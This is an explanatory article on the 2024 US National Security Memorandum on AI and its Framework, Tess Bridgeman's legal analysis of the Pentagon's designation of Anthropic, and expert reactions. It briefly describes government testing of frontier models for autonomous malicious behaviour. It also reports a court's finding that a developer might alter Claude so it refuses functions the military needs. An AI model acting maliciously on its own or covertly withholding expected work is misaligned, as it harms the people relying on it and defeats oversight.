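# Tess Bridgeman and the October 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI

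## What the memorandum told agencies to do

Tess Bridgeman is an American national security lawyer and co-editor-in-chief of Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. According to her Just Security profile, she was deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council (NSC) under President Obama, served in the State Department's legal office, and is now a senior fellow at New York University's Reiss Center on Law and Security. She appears to have published no signed analysis of the memorandum on artificial intelligence that President Biden issued on 24 October 2024, though Just Security published a collection of expert reactions the next day.

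The memorandum, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), was the first on AI. Biden directed American military, intelligence and other security agencies to adopt AI faster, and set conditions on how they could do so. He also assigned a civilian office in the Commerce Department to test the most capable commercial models, with the consent of the companies that made them. A companion document, the Framework, came out the same day and contains most of the detailed rules.

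### Its force in law

A national security memorandum is an order from the president to subordinates in the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* traces the power to issue such orders to Article II of the Constitution. Randolph Moss, then acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, advised the White House in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) that a directive has the same substantive effect as an executive order. He cited a 1945 opinion in which the department had treated a letter from President Roosevelt as having the force of law. Moss also concluded that, unless its text says otherwise, a directive stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, until a later president acts.

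NSM-25 bound only the agencies under the president. Its rules on using AI applied to "covered agencies". Section 7(a)(iii) of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines these as the agencies of the intelligence community, plus any other agency when it uses AI as a component of a national security system. The definition excludes the Executive Office of the President. A national security system is roughly an information system used for intelligence, cryptology, military command, weapons or other military and intelligence missions, or one that holds classified material, according to the law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024).

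Under section 8(c), the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Someone harmed by an agency's failure to follow it might still have a claim under the Constitution or a statute. Section 8(b) makes every instruction subject to existing law and to the money Congress provides.

A president can withdraw a predecessor's orders, and events here closely followed Moss's reasoning. NSM-25 grew out of Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, according to the US Code notes that CounselStack reproduces. The revocation did not by itself cancel the memorandum. In an order printed in the Federal Register (2025), Trump then told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. NSM-25 remained formally in force until June 2026, when Trump rescinded and replaced it in a single sentence,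 section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

### Why Biden issued it

Section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave two senior White House officials 270 days to submit a proposed memorandum on AI and national security. The memorandum had to cover AI used in national security systems or for military and intelligence purposes. The order called for specific risk-management practices where such AI might affect the rights or safety of Americans and, "in appropriate contexts", of other people, and for continued action against adversaries' use of AI. The deadline fell in late July 2024, and Biden signed the memorandum about three months later.

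In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for the federal government, issued Memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*. It set minimum practices for federal AI that affects people's rights or safety, but did not cover national security systems. This gap meant that an agency could have been required to take more care with a benefits calculator than with a tool for identifying suspected terrorists.

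Section 2 of NSM-25 sets three objectives: to lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI; to harness powerful AI for national security, with appropriate safeguards; and to continue building a stable international framework for governing AI. Biden's instructions to agencies under these objectives included speeding the arrival of foreign AI experts (section 3.1), treating foreign spying on American AI developers as a matter for intelligence collection (3.2), simplifying procurement (4.1), and writing a diplomatic strategy on international norms within 120 days (5). A classified annex covered other matters, including countering adversaries' AI.

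### Frontier AI

Much of the memorandum concerns frontier AI models. Section 7(a)(v) defines such a model as a "general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", judged by widely accepted public benchmarks or by similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall capability. The test is relative and has no threshold of size, cost or computing power, so an unchanged model can drop out of the category when better ones arrive. The definition leaves open how near the cutting edge a model must be.

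Biden explains in sections 1(d) to 1(g) why he concentrated on such models. The recent advances had come mostly from outside government and relied on computing power and expertise concentrated in private companies, whereas national security institutions had pioneered the earlier technologies listed in section 1(b), including radar, satellite navigation and nuclear propulsion. Better algorithms, more efficient hardware, heavy investment and larger training data sets were driving the advances, and these trends showed little sign of fading. Because the new systems were general, one shared model might do work that had previously required many separate tools, which would mean reorganising agencies as well as buying software. Biden warned that the government would lose ground to strategic competitors if it moved too slowly.

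Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* that, because of this focus, NSM-25 mostly leaves out the AI of 2012 to 2022, such as face recognition, which already had significant military and intelligence uses. The Framework covers AI of every kind. The government's testers of frontier models would thus have no interest in an older face-matching program, but an agency that used it to track people would still have to follow the Framework.

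### Who tests the models

Section 3.3 concerns commercial models and the harm people might do with them. Biden made the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, the government's primary point of contact with private developers for testing. A senior official quoted by CSIS called the memorandum AISI's "formal charter". Covington noted that the institute had already announced agreements in August 2024 with two American AI companies for access to major new models before and after release.

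AISI's main tasks had dates attached. Within 180 days, "subject to private sector cooperation", it had to pursue voluntary preliminary testing of at least two frontier models before their public release. The testers were to find out whether a model could:

- help with offensive cyber operations;
- speed the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behaviour on its own;
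- automate the making of other models with such abilities.

AISI would then share its findings with the president's national security adviser, other agencies as appropriate and the developer. Within the same 180 days, it had to publish guidance for developers on testing and managing risks, and develop or recommend benchmarks for scientific, mathematical, coding and general reasoning ability. It also had to report to the president within 270 days and at least once a year after that.

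All of this depended on companies agreeing to take part. Section 3.3 gives agencies no power to demand a model or delay its release. If AISI or another agency concluded that a model could do significant harm to public safety, AISI was to pass the finding to the developer, with any recommendations. On the timetable, Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024) quoted one observer who thought companies could at least begin testing within 180 days, since AISI was already working with them, but questioned how this would fit with testing guidance due at the same time.

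AISI led the unclassified work. Tests that needed secret information went to agencies that already held it, in an arrangement that depended on the kind of danger:

| Danger under test | Responsible body | Classification | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological, chemical, autonomous behaviour | AISI | Unclassified | Two or more models by 22 April 2025 |
| Offensive cyber | National Security Agency (NSA), through its AI Security Center | Classified | Ability to test by 21 February 2025 |
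| Nuclear and radiological | Department of Energy, mainly through its nuclear security agency | Both | Ability to test by 21 February 2025; first evaluations by 22 April 2025 |
| Chemical and biological | Department of Energy, Department of Homeland Security and AISI | Classified | Joint plan by 22 May 2025; Energy pilot project by 21 July 2025 |

The NSA "shall develop" its testing capability, while the Department of Energy has the weaker instruction that it "shall seek to develop" its own. But the Energy task is much more detailed. The department had to complete its initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, and to test the model both as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might bring out dangerous abilities. Every agency that ran or paid for safety tests had to send AISI the results within 30 days, subject to the rules on secrecy.

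Under section 4.2, the agency that wanted to use a model was responsible for judging whether it was fit for the government's own national security use. Section 3.3(d) excluded that judgment from AISI's responsibilities.

Biden's term ended on 20 January 2025, 88 days after he signed the memorandum. The few deadlines of 30, 45 and 60 days fell within his term. The deadlines for testing models and for putting safeguards on agencies' own AI fell under his successor, and CSIS had noted before the election that this would happen whoever won.

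### Rules for the agencies' own AI

Section 4.2 makes the head of each covered agency responsible for monitoring and reducing the risks of that agency's AI. It lists nine kinds of risk, including physical harm, invasion of privacy, discrimination, leaks of training data, and operators who do not understand what their tools can do. It leaves most of the method to the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The Framework was kept separate so that a committee of deputy heads of departments, meeting under the NSC, could amend it without asking the president to sign a new memorandum.

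Every federal use of AI was to fall under either the Framework or OMB's ordinary rules. The Framework applied to both new and existing AI used as a component of a national security system. It deferred to a separate Pentagon directive for autonomous weapons.

Its strictest category, prohibited uses, barred covered agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing any of nine things. Some concerned civil liberties: tracking people solely because they exercise constitutional rights, unlawfully suppressing speech or access to a lawyer, unlawfully disadvantaging people by race, religion, sex or similar traits, and inferring someone's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone. Agencies also could not use AI to infer emotions, except for a lawful and justified reason, or to make the final determination of a person's immigration status. They could not remove the human "in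 the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

The remaining two are closer to conditions than bans. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if it had rigorously tested the system and had trained staff oversee the estimates. It could issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output if it warned the reader. Even so, the list went beyond the rules for the rest of government. Covington pointed out that OMB's memoranda contained no categorical prohibitions.

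Most of the agencies' work concerned the next category down, high-impact AI. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights, safety, democratic values or international norms. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against that definition. They also had to presume that a use was high-impact if the AI controlled or significantly influenced certain activities, such as real-time biometric tracking for military or police action, or decisions on asylum. Because "significantly influences" is a lower bar than "a principal basis", an agency could not avoid the category merely by showing that an official had also weighed other evidence.

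Starting 180 days after the Framework's release, covered agencies had to follow a set of minimum practices to use high-impact AI. They had to assess the system's purpose, benefits and risks, examine the quality of the data, and test the system in realistic conditions. They also had to look for harmful bias, train the operators, keep a human accountable for decisions, and keep monitoring the system in use. Under these practices, an agency should not use the AI if its benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, or if testing fails to confirm that it works as intended. The Framework uses "should" for both conditions, but "must" or "shall" in much of the surrounding text.

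To oversee compliance, the Framework gave each covered agency 60 days to have a chief AI officer and an AI governance board of senior officials from its legal, privacy, budget, security and operational sides. The chief AI officer or a designee chaired the board. Each year the agency had to send the national security adviser an inventory of its high-impact AI, with the purpose, benefits and risks of every use. Privacy and civil liberties officials were to receive complaints and report on their oversight at least once a year, publicly where secrecy allowed. Agencies also had to ensure that whistleblower protections covered staff who raised concerns about AI.

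The chief AI officer's job was awkward because the same person had to promote AI within the agency, remove barriers to its use, and enforce the rules that restricted it.

### A watchlist tool under the Framework

Suppose an intelligence agency acquires a model that reads travel records, intercepted messages and informants' reports. The model scores each person for links to terrorism and passes the highest-scoring names to analysts, who decide whom to propose for a watchlist.

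The agency would first check the prohibitions, which don't rule out AI in watchlisting as such. The Framework would bar the agency from using the tool to profile people solely for attending lawful protests, for example, or to infer their religion from their faces. The ban on profiling would not cover a tool that combined someone's political speech with their travel and contacts, because the profiling would not be based "solely" on the speech.

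Agencies must presume that using AI to classify a person as a known or suspected terrorist is high-impact when the classification informs decisions that could affect that person's liberty, employment, immigration status or ability to enter the country. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, also read the rules as covering watchlisting in an article for Just Security. The use is still high-impact when analysts make the final choice, because a score that determines which names they see significantly influences the outcome.

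Before using the tool, the agency would have to write a risk and impact assessment and show that the model does this job better than the alternatives. If a contractor had trained the model on data the agency could not inspect, the agency would need a sufficient description of that data from the contractor. It would have to consider whether the data covered the range of cases the tool would be used on and how to measure errors, including high scores for innocent people. It would also have to test, among other things, whether the model was markedly less accurate for some ethnic or national groups. Analysts would need training in how the model fails, and the agency would need a process to keep them from simply accepting its scores.

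To the extent practicable, an independent reviewer would also evaluate the tool for this specific purpose and give the results to the governance board. "Independent" means not directly involved in developing the tool. The reviewer could work for the same agency, or even be its chief AI officer.

Now suppose that the agency believes an attack is close and that the independent evaluation would take two months. Only the chief AI officer can waive it. White House rules forbid the officer to delegate that power, and require consultation with the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials, though not their agreement. The officer must make a written determination, resting on a risk assessment of this system in this setting, that following the practice would do one of three things:

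- increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety;
- create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations;
- cause exceptionally grave damage to national security.

In this case the officer would presumably cite the impediment to operations. The waiver could cover one or more safeguards and would last at most a year, but could be renewed. The officer could revoke it at any time and would have to reconsider it if the tool's circumstances changed significantly.

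The chief AI officer would have to report a waiver to the agency's leadership immediately, and to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days, with its scope, justification and supporting evidence. The annual inventory would list the tool as operating under a waiver. Civil liberties and privacy officers would have to describe the waiver in their annual reports under Public Law 110-53, a 2007 statute that requires those reports to go to the agency head and committees of Congress, with intelligence sources and methods protected. Each year the Director of National Intelligence would publish the total number of waivers across the intelligence community and the number still active, but would not have to name the tools.

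The Framework would not require an agency to notify the traveller whose name went on the list. It provides for notice and appeal only for federal personnel and people with job offers from an agency, and its safeguards for everyone else are duties that officials owe to their superiors. If the same model marked one of the agency's own employees as an insider threat and the employee lost access to classified information as a result, the agency would have to disclose the AI's part in that decision, as far as other law and policy allowed, and offer human reconsideration where practicable.

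## What Bridgeman has argued about AI and national security law

Bridgeman does not seem to have published a judgment of NSM-25. Just Security's archive of articles on AI, which runs to November 2026, lists two pieces under her name: a September 2024 article on military AI, written with Brianna Rosen, and a March 2026 article of her own on the Pentagon's treatment of the AI company Anthropic. The only item in the archive with the memorandum in its title is the expert collection of 25 October 2024, credited to the journal itself. Its unsigned introduction calls the memorandum a "pivotal policy development", but that is not enough to attribute the opinion to Bridgeman, who is one of two editors-in-chief. The Reiss Center on Law and Security, where she is a fellow, reported nothing by her on the subject in its news for late October to early December 2024, and its list of fellows' publications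 for those weeks has nothing by her at all. She may have commented on social media or in an interview that these lists leave out.

Six weeks before Biden signed the memorandum, Bridgeman argued in Seoul that openness about military AI would help armed forces adopt it. In 2026, she argued that the Secretary of Defense had far less legal power over an AI supplier than he claimed. Her published arguments about AI do not address the memorandum.

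### The panel in Seoul

The joint article of 26 September 2024, *Rethinking Responsible Use of Military AI*, is a short introduction to video recordings of two panels and makes no argument of its own. Both panels took place at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which brought governments, companies, academics and civil society groups to Seoul on 9 and 10 September. Bridgeman spoke on one of them, chaired by Rosen, a senior fellow at Just Security who had worked at the NSC. According to ELAC (2024), the Oxford institute that co-hosted it, the session was meant to discuss how decision-makers could turn principles for governing AI into concrete action.

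The summit ended with a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which affirmed, among other things, that humans remain responsible for military AI and that international law applies to it. Sixty-one countries endorsed the document, but roughly 30 of the governments present, including China, did not. Rosen, writing for the Carnegie Council in *From Principles to Action* (2024), called the blueprint's principles the lowest common denominator.

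Her article quotes Bridgeman as saying that putting responsible-AI principles into practice "can create efficiency, effectiveness, and legitimacy". In another remark it quotes, Bridgeman suggested that transparency helps bring this about because it "is an enabler of trust" in the systems a government builds and operates, and trust can lead to faster adoption.

This argument is aimed at people who want more military AI. Bridgeman argues that safeguards can make up for the delays a defence ministry may expect them to cause. Officers may leave a system unused if they haven't seen test results that give them reason to rely on it. Another speaker, Paul Lyons of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, put more weight on speed. He said there was an innovation race and that the first mover would set the values, though he agreed with Bridgeman about trust.

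Her two remarks, as Rosen quotes them, include no evidence that transparency has this effect, and it could have the opposite one. Publishing a bad test result should reduce trust in the system, which would be good for safety but would not speed adoption of that system. The effect also depends a lot on who sees the results, since commanders, allies and the public need different information before they trust a system.

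Rosen gave more detail on what governments should do. In a podcast recorded that week, Just Security's *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit* (2024), she listed measures that "we outlined in that panel", without saying which speaker had proposed which. They were that governments should:

- publish national policies on AI, and declassify, with redactions, their procedures for using it in national security;
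- require regular legal reviews of military systems that use AI;
- compile case studies of responsible use;
- agree with other states on how international law applies to particular uses.

Rosen deliberately said "national security" rather than "military" in the first of these. Intelligence agencies feed AI output into the targeting process, so rules covering only the armed forces would miss an early stage of the decision to use force.

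On the last measure, she thought states broadly agreed that international law applied to AI but disagreed about what it required in a given case. She recalled that differing interpretations had at times impeded joint counterterrorism operations between the United States and European partners, and she expected the same with AI. She also imagined a state using force in self-defence several months before an expected attack because an AI system had predicted one. She said the state would probably describe the prediction simply as intelligence. If lawyers had not already discussed how "imminent" an attack must be when the warning comes from a model, they would be arguing about it after the state had acted.

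### The Seoul proposals and the memorandum

In the podcast, Rosen said she hoped to see a version of Biden's memorandum in the coming weeks and thought the administration was moving towards more openness. The comparison that follows is editorial and does not represent her view or Bridgeman's.

The memorandum comes closest to the proposals in its approach to publication. Biden released both NSM-25 and the Framework, and they covered intelligence agencies as well as the military, as Rosen had wanted. Departments also had to publish their own AI guidance where feasible. But most information about particular uses, including the inventories of high-impact AI, was to stay within the executive branch.

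Those inventories also came closest to the case studies that Rosen had wanted governments to share with the public, allies and even competitors, but they were internal lists. The Framework gave agencies' legal officials a place on the governance boards, but its minimum practices mostly covered matters other than legal reviews.

The memorandum did less on international law. It required agencies to use AI consistently with that law, but Biden did not ask anyone to work out what the law required in particular cases. The law professor Ashley Deeks noted in Just Security's collection that the Defense and State Departments and the Director of National Intelligence had to evaluate whether they could develop and deploy AI jointly with close allies. Any such cooperation might still have led to some of that legal work, because partners who share a targeting tool soon have to agree on what it may lawfully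 do.

How well all this served Bridgeman's aim depends on whose trust she had in mind. The Framework's rules on testing and training gave operators and senior officials considerable grounds for trust, but outsiders had few.

Rosen also argued, from the experience of drone warfare, that policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct may work better in practice than binding regulation. NSM-25 was guidance of this kind, so Biden could issue it without waiting for Congress and Trump could replace it with one sentence. A statute is harder to undo, and Bridgeman's 2026 article is about the limits a statute puts on a cabinet member.

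### The designation of Anthropic

By early 2026 the American military relied heavily on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Until shortly before its dispute with the Pentagon over terms of use, Anthropic had provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

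In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he had directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a maker of tank parts from using Claude to write its advertisements. It would also have stopped a cloud company with a Pentagon contract from renting computers to Anthropic, which could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing its own military work.

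Bridgeman responded on 2 March in *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean*. She argued that Hegseth very probably could not lawfully make the designation, and that even a lawful one would not have the consequences he announced. Most of the article is about the second point.

The Pentagon had not yet said which law it was using. Bridgeman presumed it was 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the Secretary exclude companies from certain sensitive contracts. Under that section, a supply chain risk is the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a covered system, plant harmful functions in it or tamper with it in some other way, so as to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. The usual worry is that a foreign intelligence service will hide a back door in equipment.

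Bridgeman thought it highly unlikely that Anthropic met this definition. Both sides had acknowledged that their talks broke down over terms of use, and a supplier that openly refuses a contract term is not secretly tampering with anything. Claude was also already widely used in military and intelligence systems, and Hegseth meant to keep it there for up to six months, which she took as a sign that he did not really believe in the risk. She found no public record of the Pentagon ever designating a company under this section, though it does not have to disclose such designations. Designating an American company appeared to be unprecedented.

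She then explained that a valid designation would give the Secretary three powers under Section 3252, all within the buying process for covered systems. He can exclude a company that fails a qualification standard, such as a cybersecurity certificate. He can exclude one whose supply chain scores too poorly when the department evaluates the bids. And he can direct a contractor not to consider a particular company for a subcontract. None of these powers lets him order a contractor to sell its shares in the company or stop using its products elsewhere.

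The powers also apply to only some of the Pentagon's systems. Bridgeman explained that a "covered system" means a national security system, the category that also defined the scope of NSM-25. That category excludes routine administration such as payroll, logistics and personnel. On her reading, the military could keep using a designated company's product in its human resources offices.

A contractor might use Claude in missile software, in its own accounts department, and in a maintenance guide for civilian airliners. If the designation were valid, the Secretary could keep Anthropic out of the missile contract. The contractor could still use Claude for its accounts and the airliner guide, and could invest in Anthropic.

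Bridgeman contrasted § 3252 with Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act. Part B of Section 889 bars the government from dealing with any company that uses covered telecommunications equipment or services from specified Chinese firms, whatever it uses them for. Congress thus knew how to ban a product throughout a contractor's business, and had not done so in § 3252. She concluded that § 3252 was a procurement authority and that using it as a sanction would be an abuse of power. She expected the courts to deal with the designation, and urged Congress not to let Hegseth misuse the authority it had given him.

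The article does not mention NSM-25, which was still formally in force. The dispute nevertheless showed that the memorandum had left a president free to loosen the Framework's limits on the use of AI. Anthropic wanted its two exceptions in a contract, where the government could not change them on its own. Trump addressed contract terms three months later, in NSPM-11.

### The government's case in court

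Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. One invoked § 3252, the law Bridgeman had identified, and the other invoked 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a separate statute on the security of federal purchasing. Anthropic had to challenge the first before a federal trial judge in California and the second before the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

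Hegseth told lawmakers that Anthropic's products presented "a significant supply chain risk" and that the designation was "necessary to protect our national security". In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case went on. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during an active military conflict.

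The same court upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform functions the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This is a better argument than Hegseth's public statements, and it partly answers Bridgeman's point that the quarrel was only about terms. A developer keeps training new versions of its model, and a buyer cannot easily tell in advance what a new version will refuse to do. If Claude stopped working in the middle of an operation, the developer's principled reasons would not help the officer relying on it.

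The California judge had reached the opposite result under § 3252. She provisionally blocked the designation on 26 March and ruled against the Pentagon in late August. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Like Bridgeman, she considered the Pentagon's conduct, noting that it kept seeking a contract with Anthropic after taking action against it. That conduct undermines its claim to fear sabotage. The six-month phase-out is weaker evidence, because a department with no ready replacement might have needed the time even if its fear was real.

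The wording of the two laws may explain some of the difference. Section 3252 requires the threat to come from "an adversary", and Bridgeman's doubts about the designation rest largely on that definition. The threat can come from "any person" under § 4713, and manipulating a product's design or function is enough. Anthropic (2026) itself described § 4713 as a different statutory authority in its brief to the D.C. Circuit. The September ruling therefore does not show that Bridgeman misread § 3252, but it does mean the Pentagon found another way to do much of what she thought § 3252 would not allow.

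Her argument about the consequences has held up better. The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar the use of Anthropic's products for Defense Department work. Section 3252 would have limited the ban to national security systems. The ruling goes further than that, but it is much narrower than a ban on "any commercial activity". The contractor in the example above might lose Claude for all its Pentagon projects but still use it for the airliners.

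Axios expected the government to appeal the August ruling. After the September ruling in the other case, Anthropic said it was considering all its options, including further review.

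## How Just Security's contributors judged the memorandum

Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI* collects short reactions to NSM-25 from ten experts, the first written within a day of its release. Three had worked in the White House, Ashley Deeks and Brianna Rosen at the NSC and Suresh Venkatasubramanian in the science office. Deeks, Rosen and Brandon Pugh wrote about the Framework as if it had not yet been published, although the White House released it on the same day as the memorandum. Its text settles some questions they left open.

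Most of the ten credited Biden with making rules in a field that earlier policy had exempted. Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which made an exception for national security. He pointed out that domestic and national security uses are hard to separate at the border and in the surveillance of suspected terrorists, so such an exception can affect many ordinary people. He answered only "kind of, maybe" on whether NSM-25 placed meaningful limits on the agencies. He had more hope for the Framework, because officials could revise it as the technology changed and because it listed prohibited uses at all.

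Rosen valued having one set of rules. Until then, agencies had followed different procedures, possibly with different data and tools, which made it hard for them to work together and left some more open than others.

Venkatasubramanian praised how easy the Framework was to revise, but this could also weaken its rules. The committee of deputies in charge could add a prohibited use when a new danger appeared, or drop one that an agency found inconvenient.

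### Oversight and waivers

Deeks calls national security AI a "double black box" because the models are opaque and agencies use them in secret operations. She argued that officials should therefore have to justify their decisions to people at some distance from the operation. NSM-25 required several reports to the president or the national security adviser, but she found none that had to go to Congress.

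The Framework partly meets this objection through the annual reports on waivers. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2000ee–1, these reports go to committees of Congress and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union had complained that neither document mentioned the board. He was right, but the board would have received the reports anyway.

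This route to Congress had gaps. The statute names ten departments and agencies but not the Department of Energy, whose officers would have had to report only if the board designated the department. Its list of committees, which is not exhaustive, includes those on intelligence and the judiciary but not those on the armed services. Congress would also have learned only about safeguards that an agency had waived. If an agency claimed to have followed every rule for a high-impact use, the Framework did not require it to tell Congress that the use existed.

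Faiza Patel doubted that the reports would contain much. Earlier ones had often been "sanitized", perhaps because agency leaders vetted them. Officials could also interpret the protection for intelligence sources and methods too broadly. She also doubted that internal offices could restrain their own agencies. The Department of Homeland Security has a civil liberties office and a privacy office, but she said they had consistently failed to stop religious profiling, surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs, and intelligence reports on journalists. She wanted the government to assign some of its new AI specialists to oversight. She added that outsiders could not tell whether a given programme fell under the Framework or under OMB's ordinary rules.

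Rosen objected that an intelligence agency running its own waiver process is "grading its own homework". She wanted a mandatory external oversight board and thought whistleblower protections, though welcome, were no substitute for one. Her point applies to every covered agency, not only the intelligence agencies she had in mind.

Deeks also wanted a check inside the executive branch. She had previously argued that Congress should regulate high-risk national security AI by statute or, failing that, that the White House should set up a joint review like those that reportedly exist for targeted killings and offensive cyber operations. She suggested that the Framework's drafters send high-impact uses to a review led by the NSC and make that review hard to waive. The drafters instead left each agency to judge its own uses, and the national security adviser heard about a waiver only after the agency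 had granted it.

A joint review of every high-impact use would have been hard to run. The category included tools for watchlists and asylum cases as well as rare military operations, and a committee facing hundreds of them would probably have approved most with little thought. Reviewing only the waivers would have been more practical and answered much of Rosen's objection that agencies were judging themselves.

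Toomey's main complaint was that the memorandum did not mention notice or redress for people affected by AI, though OMB's rules for other federal AI provided for both. This slightly overstates the case against the Framework. Its list of tasks that "should be considered" for oversight officials includes procedures to redress complaints about AI, and the 2007 statute already required privacy and civil liberties officers to ensure that their agencies could handle complaints. But without notice, the complaints procedure would mostly have served people who found out by accident that AI was involved, because a traveller who doesn't know that a model produced the suspicion against her has little reason to complain about the model.

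### The prohibited uses

Patel and Toomey both thought the prohibitions were too narrow, and both gave the example of the ban on profiling or tracking people based "solely" on their exercise of constitutional rights. Patel wrote that an agency can typically find some other factor to cite. Toomey said that Homeland Security and the FBI had long avoided similar restrictions in this way.

The text of the White House's Framework supports them. The word "solely" also limits the bans on inferring religion or politics from biometric data and on circulating AI-produced intelligence without a warning. Two more prohibitions forbid only what is already unlawful. The immigration ban covers the final determination, so a model could do everything before an officer signs. The bans on inferring emotions and on estimating casualties have exceptions. Only the nuclear prohibition has no obvious loophole. All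 nine prohibitions also apply only when an agency acts "with the intent or purpose" of doing what is forbidden, so they do not cover a tool that has the same effect by accident.

Other parts of the Framework made up for some of this. Chief AI officers could waive the minimum practices but not the prohibitions. Department heads had to add their own prohibitions where needed and publish them, except for any classified annex. A use that escaped a prohibition often fell into the high-impact category. An agency might avoid the word "solely" by using a tool that combined protesters' posts with their travel records, but Patel noted that social media monitoring counted as high-impact when it took place in the United States or affected Americans. The agency could still have used the tool, but only after testing it for errors and bias.

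Pugh, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried instead about forbidding too much. He argued that AI can defend the same values that its misuse threatens, that nobody yet understands all its advantages and drawbacks, and that China will not respect American limits. A list of forbidden uses drawn up in 2024 might rule out something valuable that nobody had thought of, so he wanted officials to review the categories at the start and keep reviewing them. He was also wary of giving so much of the work to a civilian office in the Commerce Department.

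This is a reasonable argument for revising the rules often, which the Framework allowed, but a weaker one for having fewer rules. Pugh named no useful application that the prohibitions would have blocked, and the qualifications that Patel and Toomey disliked made the prohibitions less likely to block one. For high-impact uses, an agency could get a waiver if it faced an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The greater burden was probably the time and staff needed for assessments, and it would have fallen hardest on small agencies with many tools.

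### Frontier models, allies and treaties

Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, supported the measures to expand computing capacity and protect AI companies from spies. He objected that the memorandum focused too much on frontier models, which were expensive and offered uncertain returns for defence. He wrote that many of the most transformative military uses of AI so far had little to do with frontier models, and that NSM-25 did little to support further progress in those uses.

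Drexel's doubt about frontier models looks weaker now than it did in 2024. The military came to rely heavily on Claude, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026 to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. But wide adoption does not prove that the models are worth their cost or refute his complaint about neglected alternatives. A better target-recognition program may still save more lives than a chatbot.

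He also thought Washington talked too much about norms and built too little AI infrastructure in poorer countries, where China was offering practical help and could gain influence over standards. Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law at Liverpool John Moores University, wanted the United States to go much further on norms. The memorandum referred to international law without naming the branches that matter for military AI, such as the law on when states may use force, human rights law and international criminal law. He said the 2023 political declaration it endorsed dealt only with international humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in war.

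The Framework names humanitarian law and human rights law but leaves out the others. Chengeta pointed out that the declaration refers to minimising unintended bias, whereas human rights law requires states to eliminate discrimination, intended or not. A targeting system with a small but persistent error against one ethnic group might satisfy the declaration and still violate human rights law.

Chengeta wanted Washington to lead work on binding treaties, perhaps a general convention with separate protocols for technologies such as autonomous weapons. Pugh's point about China is a serious difficulty for this proposal, because if rivals refuse to sign a treaty, or sign and ignore it, it restrains only the countries that comply. Chengeta saw non-binding declarations as useful steps towards a treaty, so he and Pugh disagreed mainly about what the declarations should lead to.

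Two contributors focused more on power than on rules. Keith Dear, a former adviser to the British prime minister, thought allies should be relieved that the United States had a plan to beat China to superhuman AI, but alarmed at how dependent on Washington they would become. Justin Hendrix, editor of Tech Policy Press, thought the memorandum's repeated appeals to human rights distracted from its purpose of spreading AI through military, intelligence and police work, using technology that a handful of companies controlled.

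### What Trump revoked and what he kept

Patel warned that the policy might not survive the new year. Pugh also doubted that it was sure to outlast Biden, noting that Republicans had already called for repeal of Biden's executive order on AI, but he expected the parties to agree that private companies have a central role and that national security needs AI. NSM-25 lasted 19 months, most of them under Trump, and its replacement bears out both the warnings and Pugh's expectation.

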